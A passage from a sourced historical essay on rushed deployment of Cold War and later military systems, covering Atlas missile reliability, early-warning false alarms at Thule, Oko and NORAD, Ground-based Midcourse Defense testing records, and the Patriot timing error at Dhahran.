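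The museum cites no documents for its account, and it gets at least one detail wrong. It lists liquid hydrogen among the Atlas's propellants, but according to Neufeld's official history they were liquid oxygen and RP-1, a kind of kerosene. Neufeld's figure for Convair's share of the work still supports the museum's explanation, because crews who had relied so heavily on Convair would have struggled without it.

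*Atlas Missile 47D*, from the same enthusiasts' website, also gives evidence for at least one of the failed launches. It reports that an Air Force crew launched an Atlas from Vandenberg on 12 September 1960 and that its sustainer engine, the one meant to burn longest, lost thrust. That sounds more like faulty equipment than a crew's mistake, so better training would not have fixed every problem. In May 1961, six months into Golden Ram, Bradley still named the crews as one reason for his 50%. The count of five failures and the rule of five successes are less certain, because they come from the museum's account.

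The rule, whatever its exact terms, did not delay deliveries. The Air Force handed the last two Atlas D squadrons to SAC in March 1961, about halfway through Golden Ram.

### Repairs in the field and an early retirement

Zoeckler confirmed to the House committee that the Air Force was modifying missiles after putting them on their pads. Each new squadron received a better missile than the one before, and bringing the early squadrons up to the same standard would take more money. Anderson had warned the year before that improving a system's reliability in the field was usually expensive and complicated.

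The extra cost is clearest for the launch sites. When the missile's design changed, the Army's engineers often had to rip out finished work and start again. By April 1962 they had issued 2,676 changes to the construction contracts for the Atlas D, E and F sites. The changes added $96 million, or 40%, to the original price.

The fiscal 1961 budget for the Atlas's ground equipment also rose, from $367.2 million to $606.6 million. About $113 million of the increase was mainly for larger squadrons, which the Air Force might have wanted even in a slower program. Another $30 million paid for work that the Air Force moved from the factory to the bases, and the remaining $96 million covered higher costs for equipment, technical data and installation.

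Concurrency does not explain all of this. The planned number of Atlas squadrons grew from four to twelve during construction, and the Air Force kept asking for stronger shelters. Strikes also interrupted the work, including a two-month stoppage in Kansas.

The Titan programme avoided some rebuilding by waiting for one test. Its engineers did not know whether a large liquid-fuelled missile could survive the heat and noise of a launch from inside a silo, so they did not design the first squadrons to depend on it. They fired one-sixth-scale models, then ran the engines of a full-sized missile while holding it down in a silo at Vandenberg. In May 1961 they successfully launched one from the silo. The programme's director told the House committee that the Titan II would not need many modifications because the measurements closely matched the engineers' calculations.

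Air Force planners had known from the start that the Atlas would be a costly stopgap. *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958), an Air Force memo, calls first-generation ICBMs expensive and recommends against moving too much money from bombers to missiles until the missiles' reliability and accuracy were assured. By August 1961, with most of the Atlas squadrons still unfinished, officials were already discussing when to retire the missile. In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the Defense Secretary to put off the decision for another year. He argued that the government had already spent most of the money and that the Soviet Union would have to aim weapons at the missiles.

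All 132 Atlas sites were in operation together for only 17 months, from December 1962 to May 1964. The Air Force had planned to keep the Atlas D until 1967, but between May 1964 and March 1965 it withdrew all three models from almost every base. The Atlas E had served for 40 months, the same length of time planners had originally allowed for building its bases.

The Minuteman made the Atlas hard to justify. Crews had to load the Atlas with liquid oxygen before each launch, and it took about 15 minutes to respond to an order, or ten for the Atlas F. The Minuteman's solid fuel was always ready. A Minuteman launcher also cost $500,000, compared with $3.6 million for an Atlas silo. An April 1964 memo in the same catalogue of declassified documents, written to argue for keeping the old B-47 bomber, calculated that the B-47 could put a weapon on target more cheaply than the Atlas E.

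The Air Force scrapped 41 of the retired missiles before someone suggested using the others to launch satellites. By 2004, when the last rocket based on the missile flew, Atlases of all kinds had succeeded in 477 of 576 launches, or 83%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas*. Engineers had changed the rocket a great deal by then, but the record suggests that the basic design was sound and that SAC had received it too early.

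## Early-warning systems put on watch before they had met their surroundings

A warning system's failure can be less obvious than an Atlas explosion. The system can report an attack that isn't happening, leaving the officers on duty a few minutes to decide whether to believe it. This can happen even after the system has passed every test, because its builders can test only for the things they think of. A radar that correctly ignores meteors may never have been tested against a rising moon, a passing satellite or a truck parked near its antenna.

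Making the equipment less sensitive to reduce false alarms risks filtering out a real missile, because several things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat much as a missile's exhaust does. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) calls finding the right balance a continuing problem. The safest approach is to run a new system for months in its real surroundings without acting on its alarms, but a government that expects an attack may not feel able to do that.

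### Chain Home

Britain deliberately fielded the first large radar network in an imperfect form. The government feared German bombers and began building Chain Home, a line of coastal stations, after a successful experiment in February 1935. Robert Watson-Watt, the physicist in charge, used long radio waves because he could get transmitters for them at once, although shorter waves would have located aircraft more precisely. He argued for giving the armed forces the third-best design, since the second-best would come too late and the best would never come. About twenty stations were on watch when war broke out in September 1939.

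The stations faced the sea, but they also picked up echoes from aircraft behind them, and the operators had to work out which side an echo came from. On 6 September, three days after Britain declared war, the Royal Air Force sent up fighters in response to a false alarm of a German raid. The usual explanation is that a station in Essex showed friendly aircraft to the west as if they were approaching from the east, and that the fighters then made the raid appear larger. Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes and killed one of the pilots, Montague Hulton-Harrop. The radar was only part of the cause, because the Spitfire pilots also failed to recognise the Hurricanes as British.

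In the summer of 1940 the same stations usually detected German formations before they crossed the Channel. The RAF's fighters could wait on the ground instead of wearing out pilots and engines on patrol, which was important for the smaller air force. Waiting for a better radar would have been a mistake, because the cavity magnetron, which made powerful short-wave sets possible, first ran in a laboratory in February 1940. But the RAF had rehearsed for years how to direct fighters from radar reports, and a false alarm normally wasted only some fuel.

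### The moon over Thule

The American radar at Thule had no enemy aircraft to practise on, and a mistaken alarm there could set nuclear bombers moving. Each of its four antennas sent out two fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizontal. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would cross the lower beam and then the upper, and computers would estimate its path from the echoes. A separate tracking radar, with a dish 70 to 80 feet across, would then follow the object to help rule out false alarms and show where a real missile was heading.

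The Pentagon's spending ceiling forced the Air Force to cut this design. Ray records that it gave up a third fan, some of the transmitters and, for the time being, all three of Thule's trackers. Haste had already kept the trackers out of the plan for Thule's opening, and the shortage of money delayed them further. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a secret study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, describes that plan, which dates from January 1958, four months before the ceiling. The Defense Secretary wanted Thule working in 1959, and the site was to open with only scanning radars because engineers were still developing the trackers.

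In August 1960 the Air Force approved a single tracker for Thule. Builders started work on it in October, the month the site went on watch, and testing lasted until December 1961. The rest of the warning chain was incomplete too. At NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, the new displays were having problems, and technicians did not finish the data links to Thule until December 1960. The second of Thule's two main communication routes opened in September 1961.

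On 5 October 1960, the moon set off the top alarm, level five. Its radar echoes appeared in the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, in the upper one. A missile would have climbed much faster, because it should have reached its target in well under an hour. The computers also predicted no points of impact, which Ray gives as the officers' reason for treating the alarm as false.

A radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return. An echo takes about 0.03 seconds from 2,500 nautical miles away, the estimated range of Thule's scanning radars, and 2.6 seconds from the moon. In that time a radar of that range could have sent out dozens more pulses, and the equipment can match the echo to one of those instead. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the lunar echoes looked exactly like echoes from much nearer missiles. The same article praises the radars for meeting every specification,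 but the specifications apparently did not cover lunar echoes.

Over the next nine months the site produced false alarms from three other sources. The table follows Ray's account.

| Source | What the radar reported | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The moon | Lower fan, then upper fan | A filter that kept lunar echoes out of the computer |
| Vehicles near the antennas | One fan only | Kits that suppressed the vehicles' electrical noise |
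| Signal generators for maintaining the receivers | One fan only | A rule that technicians use them only in screened rooms |
| Satellites and their fragments | Both fans, at Thule and at the Alaskan site | A modification in July 1961 |

A missile should have crossed both radar fans, so officers could easily dismiss signals from vehicles and generators, which did not. Satellites were harder to dismiss because they did cross both. Ray's summary of the requirement mentions neither satellites nor the moon.

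None of the fixes needed a new radar, and all of them were in place before the tracker finished its tests. A month of trial running would probably have revealed the problem with the moon, because the moon orbits the Earth in about 27 days, and ten months would have revealed all four problems. The Air Force would have had to find the same faults in a slower programme, but because it put the system on watch early, it found them while bomber crews were waiting to act on the alarms.

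Jamming was more expensive to deal with. The 1957 requirement had included protection against it, but after tests in the summer of 1961 Air Defense Command wanted ten more changes, estimated to cost over $40 million. The Air Force made three "hasty" fixes within a year for $160,000. The Defense Secretary then authorised no more than $28 million for the permanent ones, and the Air Force did not expect to complete them until 1966.

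Communications failures also caused an alarm. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) describes how SAC lost contact with the radar sites and with Colorado simultaneously at five o'clock one morning in late 1961. Berlin was in crisis, and an enemy might well have begun an attack by destroying the radars, so SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, ordered his alert bombers to the runways. The lines came back after about four minutes. SAC had several lines so that one could replace another, but they all ran through one point, and the trouble occurred there. Testing each line separately would not have revealed this shared weakness.

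### Did the moon nearly start a war?

Popular accounts of the moon alarm are much more frightening than Ray's. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the radar indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. He gives no source for the figure and points out that accounts of the officers' reaction range from calm checking to a "sense of panic".

The 99.9 per cent figure may have been someone's interpretation of alarm level five, but it cannot have been a realistic probability. If the chance of a Soviet attack in any month was one in a thousand, and a new radar gave one false alarm a month, there would be a thousand false alarms for every real one, and an alarm would be right about 0.1 per cent of the time. For alarms to be right 99.9 per cent of the time, the radar could give a false one only about once in a million months, or 83,000 years, but Thule gave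 its first within a week of going on watch.

The accounts disagree about what the radar reported. Fryklund, writing eighteen months later, mentions a signal that one missile was on its way. Time's *Actuals*, a review of a television re-creation, describes more than a hundred objects on the screens and officers thinking of advising Washington to retaliate. But in that version too, the computers predicted no impact points, and the commander decided there was no attack.

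The most dramatic versions contain errors that make them hard to trust. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a Danish peace chronology, repeats a story from a popular book in which crews fuelled missiles and "fingers were definitely placed on buttons". It calls the Greenland radar White Alice, which was really a communications network in Alaska. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* credits a commander named Slemon with calling off the alert because the Soviets would not bomb their own leader. This is plausible, since Khrushchev was in New York that week, and his presence could have been a second reason to doubt the warning. But the article puts the radar system's cost at $1.2 billion, while Ray's figures for all three sites add up to $895 million.

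Ray wrote his history for Air Defense Command, which had an interest in looking calm, but the history was classified, so he had little reason to reassure the public. Wainstein and colleagues also found that both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. Some bomber crews may still have prepared to leave. Time describes a "frantic flap" with bombers poised on the runways, and Fryklund says SAC responded quickly but stopped well short of war. SAC could tolerate some mistakes of that kind because it could recall bombers after take-off, unlike missiles.

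### The Oko satellites

The Soviet Union spent ten years preparing its first warning satellites, but they still produced a serious false alarm. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, traces the satellites to a 1972 plan for a combined network of radars and satellites. The network was meant to let Soviet leaders launch their missiles before American ones arrived.

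The satellites, called Oko, flew in long, narrow orbits and viewed the American missile fields from the side, so that the flame of a rising missile stood out against black space instead of appearing against the Earth's surface. Each satellite had a suitable view for only about six hours a day, so continuous watch needed at least four. The full design had nine. The designers knew that sunlight, direct or reflected off clouds, could blind a satellite, and they wanted others to be watching from different positions when that happened.

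The satellites were very unreliable at first. Of the 13 launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried a charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground. By the time engineers removed these charges in 1983, the charges had destroyed 11 of 31 satellites, including a few that had never reached their working orbits.

The Soviet military accepted its early-warning satellite system for limited service in 1978, when it rarely had more than two satellites working. The satellites could not see the operational American missile bases because their paths over the ground lay about 30 degrees too far west. Podvig thinks they were probably watching test launches from Vandenberg in California. Controllers moved the satellites into position in early 1981. More launches brought the number in service to seven in 1982, and the system began combat duty after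 little more than a year of observing the bases.

In September 1983 the system reported American missiles that did not exist. According to Podvig, the software could not properly handle reflected sunlight. This failure differed from Thule's because the designers had anticipated sunlight and added extra satellites partly for that reason. By Podvig's dates, seven satellites were working that month, so a shortage of satellites does not explain the alarm.

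Hackaday's *The False Alarm That Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* (2021) tells the story of Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty. The screens showed five missiles, which seemed to him too few to start a war. He also knew the satellites were new, and radar operators could not confirm any launches, so he reported a malfunction. He felt sure he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

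The evidence for the technical cause is firmer than the evidence for Petrov's decision, which comes mainly from his own later recollections. It is also unclear what would have happened if he had reported an attack. The Soviet military wanted the system to detect a massive strike and did not require it to detect isolated launches, so his superiors would also have had good reason to doubt a report of five missiles. But Podvig points out that warning procedures had to be almost automatic, with little or no time to correct a mistake. Reporting the alarm as genuine could therefore have made the situation much more dangerous.

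There is also no good evidence that fear of the United States determined the date Oko went on watch in 1982. Podvig's explanation is that by then the system could watch the missile fields continuously, with more than one satellite for most of the day. The Soviet Union had warning satellites because of the United States, but that doesn't show that anyone brought the date forward. The system's acceptance in 1978 looks much more premature, because it had about half the satellites it needed and was watching the wrong place, but Podvig doesn't give a motive for that date. Oko therefore helps show how warning systems fail, but it is weak evidence of how a race affects them.

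### False alarms at NORAD in 1979 and 1980

NORAD had been on watch for more than twenty years when it gave its best-known false alarms. They came from a new computer system whose development had not been rushed. The Air Force began the replacement programme in 1968 and planned to reach initial operational capability in 1976, but GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that the date had slipped to November 1981.

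GAO blamed the system's deficiencies on divided management and a 1970 order to use the military's standard computers, which were not powerful enough. Eight contractors worked on the system under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. By 1978 NORAD had postponed 49 of its missile-warning requirements because the computers lacked the capacity. The Air Force nevertheless accepted the deficient system in September 1979, according to GAO's summary of its findings. It relied on the NORAD system two years before the planned date for initial operational capability (IOC), whereas at Thule it had declared IOC before the equipment was ready.

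On 9 November 1979, two months after the system was accepted, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. NORAD had been testing software on the computers that handled real warnings. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. The test data had reached the warning displays in a way that NORAD's commander later admitted his staff could not reproduce.

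The collection takes its title from a story in the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. An aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The story is second-hand and may combine two incidents. The false alarm caused by exercise data happened in November, but Hart and Goldwater report that another began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980.

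That June alarm began at SAC, where the display showed two missiles from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. He also called NORAD, which had detected nothing. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and after that the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines. Officers at all the command posts soon concluded that the data were wrong, because their satellites and radars had detected no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different posts showed different attacks.

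Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. To check its lines, NORAD continually transmitted a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD staff could not see this because they had no display of outgoing messages. Simply comparing each outgoing message with the original data would have caught the error.

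The fault had already appeared for six seconds on 28 May, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter. After the alarm of 3 June, programmers added a check to recognise the fault. On 6 June NORAD ran the system as before to find the cause. The false missiles returned, the new check did not identify them immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then added a display of its outgoing messages and changed the line check so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors before alerting the crews.

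These incidents stood out from a great deal of routine doubt. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual readings or changes to the sensors, nearly seven a day. They held another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four events led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people:

- a falling rocket body in October 1979
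- the simulated attack in November
- a Soviet training launch in March 1980
- the faulty chip in June

Nobody ever called the final kind of conference, which would have included the president.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data. They were less sure that the same people could recognise a real attack if stray data came just before it. Some confusion continued even after the officers decided the June warning was false, and a Pacific command aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks the risks were greater than officials admitted. A false alarm during a political crisis, or at the same time as a Soviet missile test, might have led jumpier officers to launch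 the bombers.

It would be hard to blame any of this on a race. The programme was years late, and GAO (1985) attributed the false warnings to a faulty chip and lax test procedures. The new computers had gone into use without a separate place to test software, but the programme had had eleven years to build one, so haste is an unlikely reason for the omission. After the alarms, faster approvals helped NORAD get a test centre and do more testing. Hart and Goldwater report that officials gave the approvals in under two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18, and that the centre began limited operations in September 1980. It cost $16 million.

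### Satellites in short cycles

The United States is now buying warning satellites faster than it ever has. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, orders them in batches about two years apart, largely because China and Russia have built hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre and fly lower than ballistic warheads. Like Watson-Watt, the agency prefers a good-enough system on time to a better one later. It ordered its second batch of tracking satellites in 2022, before the first batch had flown.

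Each satellite in low orbit sees a missile only briefly, so the network depends on laser links to pass data quickly between satellites. GAO reported in February 2025 that the agency was investing in further batches of satellites without having fully demonstrated these links in space. By December 2024, one of four contractors had demonstrated three of eight planned laser capabilities, another had demonstrated one, and the other two had demonstrated none. In January 2026, GAO found that the agency had also overestimated how ready some of its technology was, and urged it to be more realistic about the risk of late delivery.

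Because the satellites are meant to last only about five years, engineers can correct a fault in the next batch instead of living with it for decades. But the correction comes late if the agency orders that batch before anyone finds the fault. The Space Force also has older warning satellites in much higher orbits, a check that Thule lacked in 1960. While they remain on watch, operators can compare the new satellites' reports with theirs for months before anyone has to act on the new reports alone.

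## Missile defences deployed before realistic testing

A missile defence must detect an attack and then hit the missile. Engineers can leave a radar running for months to see what goes wrong, but every full trial of an interceptor uses up the interceptor and a target. In 2004 the United States began putting the interceptors of its main defence against long-range missiles into silos, before it had ever tried to hit a target with the complete interceptor.

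### From launch to collision

The purpose of Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is to destroy warheads in space, after the enemy missile's engines have burned out and before the warhead re-enters the atmosphere. In March 2005 GAO described an engagement roughly as follows:

1. Satellites detect the launch and alert commanders.
2. Radars on land and at sea track the missile and the objects it releases, and try to pick out the warhead.
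3. When the track is accurate enough, a crew launches an interceptor from Alaska or California towards a predicted meeting point.
4. The interceptor's booster rocket releases a "kill vehicle", which has its own sensors and thrusters.
5. The kill vehicle finds the warhead and steers into it. It carries no explosive, because the collision is violent enough.

An interceptor and its target approach each other at about 10 kilometres per second, so a timing error of one ten-thousandth of a second moves the meeting point by a metre. Every step of the interception must also succeed, and the reliabilities of the steps multiply. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed together only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

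Decoys make the last step especially hard. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon can travel alongside the warhead. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004), the system's first radars could separate debris from more threatening objects, but they would also class a replica warhead as threatening. The kill vehicle would then have to distinguish on its own between the real warhead and the replica.

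### "Rush to failure"

In 1997 the Pentagon told its missile-defence office to demonstrate a national system by 1999 and be ready to deploy it by 2003, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2003). In February 1998 an expert panel under Larry Welch, a retired general who had led the Air Force, described the flight testing of American missile defences as a "rush to failure".

According to an editorial in SpaceNews, the panel complained that the programmes were flying tests to show that a system was ready to deploy, when they should have been flying them to learn how it behaved. The panel blamed unrealistic schedules and perceived urgency. Its members said that, in their experience, taking high technical risks was far more likely to cause delays, extra costs and failure than to get a weapon into service sooner.

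Flight tests of THAAD, an Army system for stopping short- and medium-range missiles, began in 1995. Eight of the first nine revealed faults, including software errors, short circuits and trouble separating from the booster. Expert reviews blamed inadequate ground testing, poor planning and weak checks before flight. One review found failures in parts that engineers usually considered low-risk. GAO reports that pressure to meet an early fielding date nearly led to the programme's cancellation in 1998.

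THAAD's manager then began requiring engineers to prove the technology before moving on. THAAD had missed in its first six intercept attempts, but it hit its target twice in the summer of 1999. After a long redesign, it succeeded in all sixteen intercept tests from 2006 to 2019, which puts the 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability at 83%. Its targets were slower than the intercontinental missiles GMD is designed to intercept, so GMD might not have matched that record even if it had taken as long.

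The Pentagon also slowed the national system, moving the deployment date from 2003 to 2005 and planning 19 intercept tests by then, the last three of them operational. In August 2000 Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reported that the test results so far justified more development but not deployment. Two of the first three intercept attempts had failed. Coyle also made 50 recommendations for better testing. In September President Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor.

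### The order to field in 2004

On 16 December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding the missile defence system in 2004. Five days earlier, the eighth intercept attempt had failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster. The main worry was North Korea. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, whose commission had warned about North Korean missiles in 1998, promised only "a very preliminary, modest capability". The Pentagon set a deadline of the end of September 2004, five weeks before a presidential election, so fear of North Korea may not have been the only reason for the date.

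Rumsfeld had already put the missile-defence programmes under the new Missile Defense Agency in January 2002 and relaxed the rules for it:

- The agency could put off applying the Pentagon's acquisition regulations until a military service took over a system.
- The services wrote no formal requirements. The agency set its own goals for cost, numbers and performance, and could change them.
- The agency's director decided which changes were significant enough to report to Congress.
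- The services would not carry out their planned operational tests before the system went on duty.

The agency could drop the operational tests because it had not yet decided to begin full-rate production. An April 2004 GAO report, also called *Missile Defense*, recommended independent, realistic tests of each version anyway. The Pentagon replied that the law did not yet require them. The lack of requirements for the system itself probably mattered as much as the lack of tests, because it left the services without firm grounds for refusing the system.

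By August 2003 the agency had shown that two of the system's ten critical technologies worked in realistic conditions. It expected to prove five more before the deadline and two radar technologies afterwards. The tenth was in Cobra Dane, a radar in Alaska that would initially be the system's main radar. It was already used to collect data on Russian missile tests, which did not require processing and sending data in real time. The agency planned no flight test of its own for Cobra Dane and hoped to test it on other countries' missile launches.

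The Pentagon classified the full text of Coyle's recommendations, but GAO's February 2004 report gives their subjects and the agency's progress.

| Subject | Number | Expected position in September 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | 20 | Work under way on most, many unfinished; one of five new intercept areas tried |
| Ground tests | 13 | Little action; realistic laboratory tests of the kill vehicle postponed for lack of money |
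| Telling warheads from decoys | 12 | More research, but no intercept test planned through 2007 against certain simple countermeasures |
| Spare equipment and requirements | 5 | Too few spare targets and interceptors; no plan to re-examine the reliability requirements |

The earlier successful flight tests were limited evidence that the system would work in a real attack, because more realistic tests had not been completed. The targets had carried a radio beacon to help the testers track them, which an enemy warhead would not carry. The testers also knew the physical properties of every object in advance. All the interceptors had flown from Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, towards targets launched from California, at lower speeds and over shorter distances than in a real attack. The agency had no plans to run a flight test in severe weather or one that the crews had not rehearsed.

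The Missile Defense Agency had scheduled two tests before the deadline, using boosters and kill vehicles of the type it meant to deploy. Neither took place in time, but the agency put interceptors into silos at Fort Greely, an Army base in Alaska, and met its fielding date. Six months later, the Government Accountability Office still called the system's performance "uncertain and unverified" and expected the system to be activated "in the coming months".

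### The intercept record

From October 1999 to December 2023, the United States made 19 attempts to intercept a target with GMD and hit it 12 times.

| Period | Hits | Failures | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | Oct 1999, July 2001, Dec 2001, March 2002, Oct 2002 | Jan 2000, July 2000, Dec 2002 | Substitute booster, one flight corridor |
| 2005 | None | Feb 2005 | First attempt with a deployed type of booster; the interceptor never left its silo |
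| 2006–2008 | Sept 2006, Sept 2007, Dec 2008 | None | Interceptors from California, targets from Alaska |
| 2010–2013 | None | Jan 2010, Dec 2010, July 2013 | Upgraded kill vehicle in 2010, older one in 2013 |
| 2014–2023 | June 2014, May 2017, March 2019, Dec 2023 | None | Targets of intercontinental range in 2017 and 2019 |

Some counts give 12 hits in 21 attempts. Those attempts include a December 2004 test that was not meant to hit anything, in which the interceptor failed to launch, and a May 2007 test in which the target failed.

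The formula for a run of straight successes does not work for a record with failures in it. The 95% lower bound is instead the reliability R at which the chance of getting at least k successes in n attempts is 5%:

Σ C(n, i) Rⁱ (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, adding up the terms from i = k to i = n

| Period | Hits | Success rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fielding | 5 of 8 | 63% | 29% |
| After fielding | 7 of 11 | 64% | 35% |
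| All attempts | 12 of 19 | 63% | 42% |

When Bush ordered the deployment, the test results could not rule out a miss rate of 70%, even in the easy conditions of those early tests. The success rate has hardly changed since. The later tests were harder, so the system has probably improved, but there have been too few tests to show by how much.

The last four attempts all succeeded, but four successes give a lower bound of only 47% on the success rate, and it is risky to pick out the best part of a record after seeing it. For example, the older kill vehicle hit its target in all three of its attempts from 2006 to 2008, but in July 2013 it failed to separate from the booster.

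Commanders could make up for misses by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor has a 63% chance of hitting and they fail independently, four of them have a 98% chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.37⁴). At the lower bound of 42%, the chance is still 89%. But at four per warhead, the ten interceptors in place at the end of 2005 would have been enough for only two warheads. A flaw in their shared design could also make all four miss.

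### Faults in the silos

The circuit pin that broke in December 2002 was on a board that once had foam around it to steady it during launch. Engineers had removed the foam to make the board easier to produce and more reliable, and the next two intercept attempts succeeded without it. The pin broke before Bush's order, so the 2004 deadline cannot have caused the failure.

The deadline is a more likely cause of later faults. In February 2005, two of the three arms supporting the interceptor in its silo did not fully retract. One part had corroded, and the shock-absorbing blocks were an older design that took more force to crush. The agency's quality officials told GAO that simple checks would have caught both problems.

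The agency's auditors examined the contractors that year and found that the lead contractor had not passed on all the essential requirements for the kill vehicle to the company building it. They concluded that the kill vehicle's reliability could not be determined, that any estimate of how long it would last probably had no sound basis, and that the production methods were too immature to build a consistent, reliable product.

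GMD officials admitted to GAO that they had become inattentive to quality control while speeding up the programme. They had known for some time that quality control was weak, but the new schedule left little time to improve it. This is unusually direct evidence that haste did damage, because it comes from the programme's own officials.

The agency had planned to field 20 interceptors by the end of 2005 at a total cost of $6.7 billion, including ships and radars. It fielded ten, partly because of an explosion at a supplier's factory. It expected the total cost to reach $7.7 billion, mostly because it had underestimated the cost of maintaining what it had fielded. After the failed launches, the agency also spent about $115 million reorganising its tests, using money meant for making two radars operational.

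GMD officials had considered using up the first nine interceptors in reliability tests instead of repairing them. They recommended doing the repairs in 2007, but the retrofits were still going on in 2012. SpaceNews quotes GAO calling them "extensive and expensive".

By then the agency had repeated the mistake by starting to deliver interceptors with an upgraded kill vehicle before testing one against a target. The first two tests, in January and December 2010, failed. The second exposed a design flaw in which vibration from the thrusters upset the guidance system. The agency had to halt production and plan more tests and repairs, and the estimated cost of confirming that the upgraded interceptor worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion. The upgraded kill vehicle did not hit a target until June 2014.

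Richard Lehner, a spokesman for the agency, told The Washington Times (2012) that some overlap was necessary because suspending suppliers until all the flight tests were complete was not practical. His argument had merit, since GAO had found that buying more of the Navy's interceptors would have meant reopening production lines at considerable expense. But in this case the agency had to stop production anyway, after it had delivered interceptors with the flaw.

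The Pentagon has since accepted longer delays. In 2019 it cancelled a redesigned kill vehicle because of technical problems, before the vehicle had flown. The replacement for the whole interceptor was then delayed 18 months by motor problems, according to Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*. Its engineers were still preparing for a design review in August 2026, more than twenty years after the first interceptors were placed in silos.

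### The argument for deploying in order to test

The Pentagon defended its approach in a June 2003 letter to GAO. It argued that Coyle would put off fielding for several years until the agency had resolved most of the doubts. The agency would instead field what it could "many years sooner", understand the limits and keep improving the system. Supporters also argued that an unproven defence was better than none. A realistic test also needs launch sites, radars and communications spread over thousands of miles, which the United States would not have until it built the system.

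The claim that the new sites would allow more realistic tests was partly right. GAO expected them to go a long way towards meeting Coyle's recommendations on flight testing. From 2006, test interceptors flew from a California base that also had interceptors on duty, and the September 2006 test used an upgraded warning radar, also in California. The agency could not have run such tests with its old Pacific range alone.

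However, the agency could have built those sites without declaring the interceptors ready for use. GAO reported in February 2004 that the two most important parts of the deployed system, the interceptors at Fort Greely and the Cobra Dane radar, would not take an active part in intercept tests until at least late 2007. Fort Greely had most of the interceptors, so most of the deployment did little for flight testing. Deployment also competed with testing for money, as the postponed laboratory tests of the kill vehicle show.

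The claim that some defence is better than none is harder to dismiss. In June 2006, as North Korea prepared to launch a long-range missile, the Pentagon switched the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system from testing to operational use. No interceptor of the deployed type had yet hit a target, but if the missile had been heading for an American city, most people would still have wanted the Pentagon to fire the interceptors. The missile failed less than a minute after launch.

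The early deployment gained less time than the Pentagon implied in its letter. An interceptor of the deployed type first hit a target on 1 September 2006, so waiting for that test would have delayed deployment by about two years. Coyle wanted much more than one successful test, which would have taken longer. But North Korea did not test a missile of intercontinental range until 2017. With hindsight there was time for a slower programme, though nobody could have known that in 2002.

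A weak defence can also do harm if leaders overestimate it. A president who believes the interceptors will almost certainly work may take more risks in a crisis than one who has been told the odds are closer to 60%.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

The Patriot missile shows that deploying a defence can reveal faults that its tests missed, and that finding them this way is dangerous. The US Army designed the Patriot mainly to shoot down aircraft in Europe and later adapted it to hit ballistic missiles. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, only three missiles of the newest anti-missile version existed, and production had to speed up for the war.

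On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery that should have defended the area did not fire, because a timekeeping error had made its computer look for the Scud in the wrong place.

After the radar detected an object, the computer predicted where it should appear next and looked only there. To do this it needed the time. The battery's clock counted tenths of a second from when the crew switched it on, and the computer multiplied the count by one-tenth to get seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals. The computer cut it off after 23 binary places:

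838,860 ÷ 8,388,608 = 0.0999999046

This is too small by about 0.0000000954. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second (100 × 3,600 × 10), so the error had grown to:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels about 1,700 metres per second, so it would have moved more than half a kilometre in that time.

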